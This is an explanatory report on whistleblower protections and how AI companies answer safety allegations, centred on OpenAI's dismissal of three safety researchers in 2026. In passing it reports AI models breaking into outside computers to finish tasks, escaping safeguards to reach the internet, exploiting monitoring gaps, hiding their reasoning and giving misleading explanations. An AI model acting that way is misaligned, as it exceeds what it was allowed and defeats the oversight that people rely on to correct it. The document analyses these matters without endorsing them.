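In an invented case, a safety tester at a large frontier developer finds that its new model, when working unattended, sometimes breaks into other organisations' computers to finish a task. She believes that such an attack on a hospital network could kill more than 50 people. Her managers know about the flaw. They follow the company's published framework, describe the risk honestly and launch the model without breaking any law. She tells her manager, then a regulator, then a reporter that the launch was a mistake. The table shows, for each report, whether each law would protect her if the company dismissed her for making it, assuming the law applies where she works.

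| Law | Telling her manager | Telling a regulator | Telling a reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| California section 1102.5 | No, unless she reasonably believes the launch broke a law | No, unless she reasonably believes the launch broke a law | No |
| California SB 53 | Yes | Yes, if she goes to the attorney general or a federal authority | No |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if enacted | Yes, if she reasonably believes the company's response was inadequate | Yes, on the same condition | No |
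| New York section 740 | Probably | Probably, since she has already told the company | No |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Only if she reasonably suspects a breach of EU law | Only if she reasonably suspects a breach of EU law | Possibly, if she also suspects a breach and the authorities failed to act or the danger is imminent |
| UK Employment Rights Act | Yes | Yes, if the regulator is a designated one and she reasonably believes the allegation is substantially true | Possibly, if going to the press was reasonable |

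Small changes to the facts would change which of her reports the law protects. If she expected an attack to injure a dozen people at most and do little damage, SB 53 would protect none of them, while New York and British law could still protect the first two. If the managers had skipped a test that their framework required, the launch would have been illegal in California, and section 1102.5 would protect what she told her manager and the regulator. She might not know which of these cases she was in until a court decided.

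Telling the reporter could also weaken a claim based on her earlier reports. If the company dismissed her the day after the article appeared, in California she could still argue that her letter to the attorney general contributed to the decision. But the company would win if it proved by clear and convincing evidence that it dismisses anyone who gives confidential information to the press.

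## How companies usually answer safety allegations

Companies usually answer safety allegations in public long before any court hears the dispute, in a few sentences that a spokesperson gives a journalist or an executive posts on X. These answers fall into seven types, and one statement often combines several. Each type can be useful to a company whether or not it has done anything wrong.

### Seven types of answer

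A company's minimal response is to decline to comment or not reply. This gives critics nothing to quote or disprove, and the story may be forgotten sooner. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had refused to sign the company's exit papers, told Fortune (2024) about a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Readers can't tell from such a line whether lawyers had advised silence or the company hadn't got around to replying.

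A general defence praises the company's record without addressing the particular complaint. Typical wordings are "we take safety seriously" and "we are proud of our approach". In May 2024, Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where he and Ilya Sutskever had led the team working on how to control future AI systems. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had for months found it increasingly hard to do crucial research. According to Silicon Republic, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that the company had called for international governance of AI before this was popular and had worked hard to release GPT-4 safely. Both claims could be true even if Leike's team had been struggling in recent months, since GPT-4 had come out a year earlier.

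A specific denial, which says that a particular factual claim is false, can end a story if it is true. A false denial can do more damage than the original allegation, as Microsoft risked when it denied the claim about Bing and then had to confirm it. In September 2026, researchers worried that models might start thinking in a hidden form that nobody could read. OpenAI said Astra did not do this, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). It accepted that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but said it had not intended this. The denial addressed the fear of hidden thinking but not the practical problem that a monitor has less to read, whatever the company intended.

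Some companies admit a fault and announce a correction. Altman's 2024 apology for the exit agreements is the best-known example. This response lets a company get some credit for candour, choose how to describe the fault, and shift discussion to the remedy, which outsiders may be unable to check. In October 2026, METR reported that OpenAI's internal monitoring, as it stood in July, had gaps that agents could exploit. OpenAI later said it had fixed most of them, but METR had not verified this, according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio.

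A company can also agree with its critics' recommendations while rejecting their allegations. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI answered an open letter from the three safety researchers it had just dismissed. It agreed that the whole industry, including OpenAI, needs to commit to keeping frontier models possible to monitor, but denied that it had dismissed the researchers for raising safety concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the reply. Agreement makes a company look reasonable and commits it to little if the recommendation is for everyone and has no deadline.

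Attacking a critic's conduct or motives shifts the discussion from the danger to the person who reported it. In July 2026 the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into its systems. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote in a shared Slack channel that it was "pretty sad" that Hacktron's researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. The flaw was just as dangerous whether or not Hacktron's methods were fair. Companies do sometimes have good grounds for complaint, because critics can break rules, exaggerate or work for a competitor.

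Finally, a company can act against the critic, such as by sending a lawyer's letter, issuing a formal warning or dismissing them. Microsoft's lawyers told Shane Jones to take down his open letter asking OpenAI to withdraw DALL-E 3. Companies rarely describe such actions as a reply to the allegation. CNN (2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed its planned "adult mode". OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee, an accusation she called "absolutely false". Colleagues may take a dismissal as a warning, whatever the reason for it.

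### Answers to broad criticism

Companies most often reply with a general defence when the criticism is also general. OpenAI gave Techopedia an unusually long one after the "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024. Its spokesperson said the company was proud of its record and its "scientific approach to addressing risk". The spokesperson cited as evidence that OpenAI had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it, and had not broadly released its voice generator or its video generator, Sora.

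The signatories had asked for four promises about what employees may say and had not complained about any of those products. OpenAI's answer was much more favourable to some of the requests than to others. The spokesperson said that OpenAI had released all former employees from the old non-disparagement agreements, which was a little stronger than its statement to Vox two weeks earlier, when it made an exception for mutual promises. For reporting concerns, the spokesperson listed an anonymous hotline, office hours with leaders and question sessions with the board, all inside the company. The signatories had also wanted a route to regulators and an independent organisation.

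OpenAI's spokesperson in effect refused the fourth promise, which was not to punish employees who reveal confidential information as a last resort, but did not say so explicitly. OpenAI said that former employees should be able to criticise it without endangering the security and confidentiality of its technology, which hostile countries might exploit. The refusal is defensible, since Joshua Achiam had made much the same objection, but it would have been easier to debate if OpenAI had named the promise it was rejecting.

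OpenAI also argued that it had a commercial reason to be careful. The spokesperson said that 92% of Fortune 500 companies used its tools and would not subscribe if its models were unsafe. This is a good reason to prevent failures that customers notice, such as false answers or leaked data, but a much weaker reason to prevent a catastrophe caused by a future model, because no customer can check for that before subscribing.

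David Robinson's criticism in October 2026 was harder to answer with a list of achievements, because he had helped produce many of them. In three and a half years at OpenAI, he helped draft its preparedness framework, which sets out how the company handles severe risks, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. He resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". According to Financial Express, he argued that AI companies need the redundancy and slow, careful planning of nuclear power plants or busy airports, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* adds that he wanted new scientific methods to ensure that models make safe choices when unobserved, before anyone builds significantly more capable ones.

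OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could "safely manage and secure", and that it paused training or held back models when it needed to slow down. According to Mint, it also said it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its monitoring.

Part of OpenAI's answer was easy to confirm. In September it had paused training of its most advanced models and decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised security concerns. But the pause came after a model had broken through new safeguards and reached the internet. Robinson mainly objected to this approach of releasing a system and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear, which he thought relied on too much optimism about solving them. The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence for OpenAI, since the company acted before the release.

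Robinson had made a judgement about culture, which no company can refute with one fact. A useful reply would have named a practice OpenAI had adopted from nuclear power or aviation, or explained why those industries were poor models for AI.

### Answers to reports of particular failures

When an allegation describes a specific event, the company has something definite to confirm or deny. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times article from September 2026, reports that two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face attack. They worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures. The Times had seen messages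 supporting this account. The article discloses that the Times is suing OpenAI over copyright.

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company was committed to safety, took every concern seriously and had internal channels for reporting problems. He added that it continued to improve its security but recognised "a need to move faster". His published remarks do not mention the emails or the executives' reply. The internal channels were also irrelevant, because the two employees had already reached the people in charge.

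Pusateri made one claim that outsiders could test, that OpenAI took immediate action on flaws reported by independent security researchers. The researchers remembered it differently. Hacktron said OpenAI had at first objected to its approach. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies security and privacy, had reported a bug that exposed ChatGPT users' private conversations on a compromised device. He said his team's report languished until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company. They were responsive, and OpenAI fixed the bug. OpenAI may have acted immediately once the right engineers heard about a flaw, but the researchers would count from when they first reported it. The dates in OpenAI's records could show how long it took to act after each report.

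OpenAI's review of the attack supports the employees' main point. The company had run the July tests without its chain-of-thought monitors. The two employees had identified a real weakness, though the measures they wanted might not have stopped the agents.

Axios's report of November 24, 2026 gave the companies less to respond to. More than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions described unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic that hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that some employees thought the problems were fixable and others wanted to stop training new models. Portfolio notes that much of this rested on anonymous accounts, and that Axios gave no measurements of how far the companies' control over their models had declined. The sources may well have been right, but a company can't easily rebut an anonymous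 description of an unnamed model, even when it is wrong.

OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had introduced new safety requirements that might slow releases. Anthropic went further and accepted that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. It said that its responsibility begins with training and that the hardest safety work is still to come. It also said that it was willing to slow down or hold models back even at a cost to its business, and that it had already delayed pretraining a recent model to strengthen security.

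The delay is the most informative part of either answer because it is a past event that auditors with access to Anthropic's records could confirm. The other parts were mostly statements of intent. Neither company disputed that some of its models behave deceptively in tests, and both have published research on such behaviour. Some employees also feared that leaders would put profit before safety, but Axios reported no response from executives to that charge, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

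### When colleagues support the warning

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew a general defence from the company and open support from some of its senior researchers. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been transparent about AI's risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The company pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and to its Responsible Scaling Policy.

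Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), had already replied to Coxon on X. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising very capable models, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

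Hubinger only partly agreed with Coxon, who had accused both his former employers of acting irresponsibly. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes a follow-up in which he said the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about future systems that improve themselves. Financial Express's article about Robinson attributed the 10% estimate to Anthropic itself.

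The two replies are good evidence for Coxon's claim about what his colleagues believed, since Hubinger and Marks were in a position to know and had no obvious reason to embarrass their employer. They are weaker evidence that the belief is true, because people who work together and read the same research may share the same mistakes.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have punished either of them. In late November, The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026) still described Hubinger as the company's head of alignment science. After Hubinger's post, Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down to give researchers time to develop effective safeguards. Anthropic defended its own record, while its chief executive endorsed much of what Coxon wanted from the industry. Both Anthropic and OpenAI kept building more powerful models.

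### How other organisations treat whistleblowers

Nobody has counted how often AI companies use each type of answer. Research on other industries has paid more attention to what employers do to whistleblowers than to how they answer the allegations. Beri and Baker studied 30 cases from 1978 to 2020, across 15 industries, taken from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. They spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case reading interviews, news reports and academic work, and filled in 58 fields about the person, the organisation and what happened.

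Between 17 and 20 of the 30 whistleblowers (57% to 67%) suffered retaliation. Harassment was the most common form, in 27% to 37% of cases, followed by unjust dismissal, in 20% to 30%. Four people received death threats. Whistleblowing helped the careers of 17% to 30% and made little or no difference to those of another 23% to 40%.

Thirty cases are too few for a precise estimate. Even if they were a random sample of all whistleblowers, the true rate of retaliation could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. Beri and Baker acknowledge that the sample is not random, because the lists contain only well-known cases.

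Retaliation probably looks more common than it is, because cases that involve it are more likely to become public. An employee who loses a job has a reason to talk to the press and perhaps to sue, and both leave records that researchers can find. When a manager thanks an engineer and fixes the fault, there is almost no record. Undercounting anonymous whistleblowers has a similar effect, because employers can't easily punish people they can't identify. Only 13% of the whistleblowers in the sample sought anonymity, and Beri and Baker think the true share is higher.

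The US Securities and Exchange Commission received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 whistleblowers, according to figures Beri and Baker cite. Many of the other tips were no doubt useless, but even the people who sent useful ones are mostly not publicly known.

The lists would also miss any case in which an employer frightened someone into silence before the report reached anyone who could act, which biases them in the other direction. Omitting quiet successes seems likely to matter more, since most workplace reports are about smaller problems than the ones that make people famous, but Beri and Baker's data cannot show this.

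A study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers by Kesselheim and colleagues (2010), which Beri and Baker cite, gives some idea of the harms that such counts leave out. Of its 26 participants, 13 reported stress-related health problems, such as panic attacks and insomnia. All had brought lawsuits that could earn them a share of the money recovered, so they too had gone much further than most people who report a problem at work.

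These figures apply only roughly to AI companies, because more than half of Beri and Baker's cases involved organisations with over 10,000 employees, and 43% involved governments. Beri and Baker suspect that AI whistleblowers face worse social consequences because the industry is small and its researchers know one another. But a company may also hesitate to punish a researcher whose friends at competitors would soon hear about it.

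### Why companies answer as they do

Lawyers have good reason to prefer short, vague statements. An opponent in a lawsuit can use any admission, or any public explanation that later changes. A company defending a dismissal in a California court would be in a weaker position if it had given the press a different reason. A false statement about catastrophic risk may also violate SB 53. A spokesperson who says the company is proud of its safety work takes almost no legal risk, because nobody can disprove the claim.

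Companies can have legitimate privacy reasons for saying little about individuals. Employees may not want complaints about their conduct made public, and witnesses in an investigation may have been promised confidentiality. OpenAI said in October 2026 that it generally keeps employment matters private, but in the same note it accused three safety researchers it had fired of a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they had described in their letter. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reported that the company gave no further details. Privacy explains why the details were missing, but it is a less convincing reason for making the accusation without them, which left the researchers with nothing specific to answer.

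Investors want to hear that a company is growing and that no scandal will stop it. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public and had to convince Wall Street that their businesses were sound while assuring governments that their models were safe enough, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic has since gone public, so its answers to allegations can now affect its share price. IBTimes UK reported that its shares fell below their initial price for the first time in early trading on November 24, the same day Axios published its report on unreleased models. Nothing shows that the report caused the fall, but executives will probably have the timing in mind when they draft their next reply.

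Companies also have to consider how their own staff will read these statements, since employees often know more than the journalist does. A denial that employees know to be false could prompt more of them to talk. Criticizing a departing colleague harshly may frighten the researchers a company most wants to keep and put off those it hopes to hire. This may be why OpenAI's note about the dismissed researchers also praised their contributions and described the company as "deeply sad".

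Companies like to show regulators and legislators, who can impose new rules, that existing efforts are working. In its reply to the 2024 letter, OpenAI mentioned the voluntary safety commitments it had made to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul, and said it had been among the first in the industry to call for regulation. Both statements could be true even if the company had treated its staff badly.

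A poor answer can also have innocent reasons. A spokesperson may have only a few hours to find out what happened in a team of hundreds, and a careful company will not deny something it hasn't checked. A company may also withhold details of a security flaw because they can help attackers. The same incentives affect honest and dishonest companies, so a vague first reply is weak evidence of whether a company is honest.

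### Leaders who share their critics' fears

AI executives often agree that their technology could be catastrophic, whereas most employers accused of making something dangerous insist that it is safe. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that all the frontier companies had by then signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei had called for binding regulation and written that "the risks are clearly here", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*.

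Some critics think the companies' talk of enormous danger is marketing. They argue that it makes the products sound powerful, raises the companies' valuations and invites regulation that would favour the companies already in the lead. Axios's journalists talked to dozens of people inside the companies over several months, found them increasingly frightened and thought it reckless not to take them seriously. Both explanations can be true, because a sincere warning can also be good for business.

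Shared fear of AI changes what companies and their critics argue about. A tobacco company that admitted its product was deadly would have conceded the main point against it, but Altman or Amodei can say that AI could be disastrous without conceding anything about whether his own company tests its models properly. He can even use the danger as a defence, usually by arguing that a company that stopped alone would leave the field to less careful competitors or to China. On this view the fault lies with the race, and only governments or a joint agreement can correct it. That may be right, but every company in the race can give the same answer, including the least careful.

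AI companies sometimes criticise one another's precautions indirectly. When OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026, Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. This claim was more useful than a general warning about AI because an evaluator with access to Anthropic's models could test it.

AI companies are unusual mainly in how they treat predictions. An employee can say publicly that the technology may kill everyone, and the chief executive may agree. When the allegations are about what a company has done, AI companies behave much more like other employers. On August 10, 2026, for example, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked Anthropic about several cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Anthropic replied two weeks later. Casar (2026) wrote back that the company had not released the logs he requested or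 fully answered most of his questions, including one about how many times in the past year a model used inside Anthropic had acted outside the computer environment it was supposed to stay in.

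## When the person who raised concerns is dismissed

When a company dismisses someone who has warned about safety, the two sides usually dispute only whether the warning led to the dismissal. The employee may call the company's explanation a pretext, meaning a stated reason that hides the real one, while the company insists that it gave the real reason.

A pretext can be true. Suppose a tester embarrasses an executive by reporting a flaw, and the company then dismisses her for claiming taxi fares against the rules, which half her department also does. She did break the rule, but that isn't why she lost her job. Managers may also sincerely believe an accusation that turns out to be wrong, which is a mistake and not a pretext. Or the offence may be real and the true reason for the dismissal, but far too minor to justify it. People arguing about a dismissal often fail to distinguish between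 a pretext, a mistaken accusation and an excessive punishment.

A dismissed employee may have both raised concerns and broken a rule, and managers may have held both against them. This is especially likely on an AI company's safety team, where researchers' concerns involve confidential designs and tests, and the people best able to help sometimes work elsewhere. A conversation with one of them can be both a useful safety discussion and a breach of policy. California courts use the burden of proof to handle cases where an employer had mixed motives, but the public has no similar procedure for judging a dismissal.

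The employer also holds most of the evidence, including the investigators' notes, the managers' messages to one another and the records of how it treated other people who did the same thing. Dismissed employees lose access to company systems on the day they leave, and copying documents beforehand may itself be misconduct. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) makes the broader point that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

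### Signs of a pretext and their innocent explanations

People who can't see the evidence have to rely on indirect signs. A sign is useful only if it is more common when a company is hiding its real reason for a dismissal than when it isn't, and all the usual signs also appear in honest dismissals.

A dismissal soon after a warning looks like punishment, which is why the AI Whistleblower Initiative wants Congress to presume retaliation when a dismissal comes within 90 days of a protected report. On a safety team, though, timing is often weak evidence. If a researcher raises a new concern every month, any dismissal will come within a month of one, whatever the reason. Timing is stronger evidence when the warning was rare, such as a first letter to a regulator.

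A dismissal is more suspicious when the employer's reasons for it change, because an invented reason is hard to keep consistent. If a company tells the employee that her work was poor, tells a journalist that she broke a security rule, and tells a court that it had abolished her post, it has probably misled somebody. But the reasons may also differ because a spokesperson shortened a long story, or because an investigation found more after the first announcement. It matters whether the company adds to its original reason or replaces it. If a company dismisses several people on the same day and gives different reasons, it may have used whatever it could find on each of them, or they may have done different things.

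A company that explains a dismissal in writing commits itself to that explanation, so a company with something to hide may prefer to explain it orally or not at all. Honest employers often do the same, because their lawyers know any document may come up in court.

How a company treated other employees for the same conduct is probably the best guide to why it dismissed the person who raised concerns. If ten people forwarded files to their personal email accounts and the company dismissed only the one who had complained about safety, the files probably don't fully explain her dismissal. The company may reply that her files were more sensitive, or that she lied when investigators asked about them, but outsiders can rarely check these claims.

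A company may also start looking for faults only after someone complains, and a determined search would find a broken rule in almost anyone's messages. But an inquiry may have a separate cause, such as a leak, and investigators who come across unrelated misconduct have no duty to ignore it. It helps to know who ordered the inquiry, when, and whether the investigators kept to the original question.

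### What the three researchers were pressing for

The researchers OpenAI dismissed around the start of October 2026 had worked together before they joined its safety staff. Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak led a 2025 paper arguing that companies should preserve the ability to monitor a model's written reasoning. Their co-authors included Jasmine Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

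By the summer of 2026, people's ability to monitor the reasoning of OpenAI's models was declining. In its safety report for the Astra model, the company acknowledged a "substantial decrease," according to Understanding AI. Korbak worked on finding the cause.

Balesni wanted companies to agree not to build designs that stop people from reading a model's reasoning. The Wall Street Journal reports that he posted Ryan Greenblatt's proposal for such an agreement in a Slack channel whose two dozen members included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Balesni says he discussed his own version with a board member and a senior executive. He later wrote that the work "requires talking daily to third parties", which makes sense for an agreement between companies.

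Korbak wanted METR to see more of OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face attack. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from viewing the company's intellectual property. Korbak says he warned internally that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI eventually allowed a limited inquiry and put him on the team that worked with METR.

Wang mainly worried that AI development was moving too fast. She coined the term "pacing" for slowing it down, and 394 OpenAI employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni.

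OpenAI's leaders shared many of these opinions. Pachocki wrote that the ability to monitor models' reasoning was "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction", and Sam Altman endorsed pacing in September. This makes it less likely that OpenAI punished the three merely for their opinions. But its leaders could still have resented how hard the three pushed, or their wish to bind the company through an agreement with its competitors.

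### The leak inquiry

On September 1, The Information published its article about Astra's design. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". Within weeks, OpenAI told staff it was investigating the leak.

The security team called in several employees and asked three of them, Balesni, Korbak and Wang, to unlock their personal phones. According to The Wall Street Journal, the company suspected them of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal messages with him. When the security officers examined the phones, they saw that some of the three had set these messages to delete automatically after a chosen time.

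Greenblatt denies giving The Information any confidential information, and told the Journal that he never shares such information with reporters. His denial covers only what he told journalists, not whether the researchers had told him anything confidential. All three say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company.

About a week after the phone checks, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. Each has described the reason OpenAI gave:

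- Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. The reason was the way he had communicated with METR. He says he heard no details of what he had said or when, and points out that "talking to METR was my job".
- Balesni wrote that OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies.
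- Wang says the only reason she heard was that she had accessed an executive's email. OpenAI had given her this access for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove it nearly a year earlier, but it didn't, and her phone showed both inboxes as one. In September she opened a sensitive email by mistake and, by her account, told the executive within minutes.

Korbak and Balesni later told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI's leaders had also cited the two researchers' use of disappearing messages. A company has some reason to worry about this, because investigators can't check deleted messages to find out whether the researchers revealed secrets. But people also use the setting to protect sensitive conversations if a phone is lost or stolen, and Korbak calls it a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley.

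### The exchange of statements

The news broke on October 1. According to Common Dreams, OpenAI did not identify the researchers, the outside organisation or the information involved. A spokesperson said the company had parted ways with three people for violating its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Zvi Mowshowitz notes in his newsletter that OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, and that it had dismissed nobody for raising safety concerns.

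A week later the researchers published their letter, addressed to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies. They denied being the source of The Information's article and said they did not know who was. They also argued that they had no motive, because the article had undermined their efforts to get companies to limit designs that people can't monitor. Their argument is plausible but hard to assess, since someone else with the same aims might have hoped that publicity would help.

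The letter also answered the specific accusations. The researchers wrote that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time" while Korbak tried to follow them, and that Balesni had checked in with his managers throughout. They added that they had heard rumours about a "shared board-level memo", which OpenAI had never raised with them and which they believed rested on a mistake. They asked the company to keep its promises to outside evaluators, to preserve its ability to monitor models, and to set clear rules for talking to outside safety organisations.

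OpenAI had received the letter before it became public, and a research leader had already told staff in a memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations. OpenAI replied publicly on October 9. It alleged a further breach of trust, said that the three had broken "clear policies", and said that it would remain "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith. In the statement, which The Indian Express (2026) reproduces, OpenAI added that it did not think a public back and forth would be productive. But according to KJZZ, OpenAI told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once.

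Later in October, The Wall Street Journal published a fuller account that revealed the phone checks and Signal's role. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the unapproved use of Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals, and that OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access to the executive's email in itself. Balesni and Korbak gave their first interview at about the same time. *Fired OpenAI researchers say independent safety audits aren't going well* (Roose and Newton, 2026) reports that both men believe OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

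The two sides agree on more than the tone of these exchanges suggests.

| Subject | Not in dispute | In dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with outsiders | Korbak's job included talking to METR | Whether he or Balesni went beyond what OpenAI allowed |
| Signal | Korbak used it to talk to Greenblatt | Whether this broke a clear rule |
| The Information's article | OpenAI investigated a leak after it appeared | Who the source was; the three deny it was any of them |
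| The executive's email | Wang had access, which was not itself the problem | What, if anything, she did wrong |
| Further misconduct | OpenAI alleges it and has published no details | Whether it happened |
| Safety concerns | All three raised them openly | Whether this contributed to their dismissal |

OpenAI's main accusation and the researchers' main denial could both be true. The company says they mishandled sensitive information, and they say they never gave confidential information to outsiders. Someone can mishandle information without sending it outside the company, for example by passing a restricted memo to a colleague. Discussing permitted subjects on an unapproved app might also count. OpenAI's complaint would then be genuine but much less serious than many readers probably imagined when they heard of a "significant breach of trust".

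### Official responses since the dismissals

Representative Greg Casar, who had reacted to the first report by saying that OpenAI seemed to be firing whistleblowers, wrote to Altman on October 29 with 19 other House Democrats. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they asked 11 sets of questions. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it a reason for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups.

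The deadline was November 13. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply, and letters like this cannot compel one, though they can embarrass a company.

None of the three researchers is publicly known to have sued OpenAI or made an official complaint. California sued the company in November, but over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents in which it allegedly lost control of its models. A lawsuit by the researchers could force OpenAI to produce its investigators' notes. They might struggle to win, even if OpenAI's reasons for dismissing them were a pretext, because California's whistleblower protections do not cover reports to METR and cover only some internal warnings.

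The researchers had also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR or sharply cut evaluators' access. But OpenAI signed up METR and other evaluators in November, and METR's task includes examining the company's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards), according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is some evidence against the theory that OpenAI dismissed the three to get rid of METR. The company was under heavy political pressure by then, however, and how much access it gives evaluators is still disputed. In December, Apollo Research's head of research accused OpenAI of withholding access it had promised, and OpenAI's research chief replied that he had misrepresented the plan, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría*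 (2026).

### Applying the signs to OpenAI's case

The timing of the dismissals, at the end of September, fits both a sincere search for a leaker and a wish to be rid of inconvenient employees. The three had raised concerns for months, and OpenAI had trusted Korbak with the METR inquiry even though he disagreed with managers about its scope. The leak then gave the company a reason to investigate staff who talked to outsiders. Over the same weeks, the attack became a political problem. On September 9, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter to OpenAI citing evidence that the company might have limited the outside audit, which was close to what Korbak had been saying internally. Nothing shows that OpenAI connected the letter with his concerns.

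The differing reasons are a little more suspicious. OpenAI dismissed all three researchers at the same hour, but told two that they had talked to outsiders in the wrong way and the third that she had read an executive's email. Its first public statement covers both complaints, since it mentions "accessing" as well as "handling" information, and the researchers may have done different things. But the later remark that Wang's access was not a problem makes her dismissal harder to understand. The complaint must then concern something she did with what she saw, and OpenAI has not said what. Nothing public connects her with the rumoured board-level memo, which might otherwise explain the complaint.

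OpenAI has not replaced one public reason with another. It has mentioned sensitive information from the start, and on October 1 it already alleged that the matter involved more than contact with an outside organisation. By late October it was describing a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. The accusation has become more serious but no more specific. That is unfair to the researchers, but it isn't a contradiction that would show the stated reason to be a pretext. The researchers' account has developed too. Korbak first said he had heard no details of what he had done wrong, and only later mentioned the disappearing messages.

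All three say OpenAI never explained in writing what information they had mishandled, which is somewhat suspicious. Concern for the employees' privacy can explain why a company tells the press so little, but not why it would keep the details from the employees themselves. Balesni invited OpenAI to write to the three with any specific concerns and predicted that it would not, because the dismissals were "pretextual". The obvious innocent explanation is that OpenAI feared a lawsuit. It may also have wanted to hide how much its investigators knew while they were still looking for the source of the leak.

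Too little is public to compare the three with their colleagues. OpenAI questioned other employees too, but outsiders don't know whether any of them had used Signal to talk to people outside the company. If many had and kept their jobs, OpenAI's objection to Signal would look selective. Hundreds of its employees signed the pacing petition, and it is not known to have dismissed any of the others over it, which slightly favours OpenAI. But the three were unusually influential, so a company that wanted to weaken their campaign would have had little need to dismiss anyone else.

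OpenAI's best answer to the suspicion that it went looking for faults is that a real leak came first, and any company would have tried to find out who had revealed a closely guarded design. If Greenblatt was the suspect, it was reasonable to question the people who talked to him, though many of them were bound to be safety researchers. The answer is again weakest in Wang's case, because her email mistake had no obvious connection with the leak. By her account, she had reported the mistake herself, so the investigators did not need to uncover it.

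The vague accusations and the lack of a written explanation may both come from one decision by OpenAI's lawyers to say as little as possible, so counting them as separate pieces of evidence would be a mistake. Girish Sastry, a former employee quoted by Mowshowitz, wrote that OpenAI "has been here many times" and relies on vague explanations until people forget. In 2024 OpenAI dismissed two other researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Repeated disputes are a reason to trust OpenAI less, but repeated leaks would also lead a company to dismiss people more than once.

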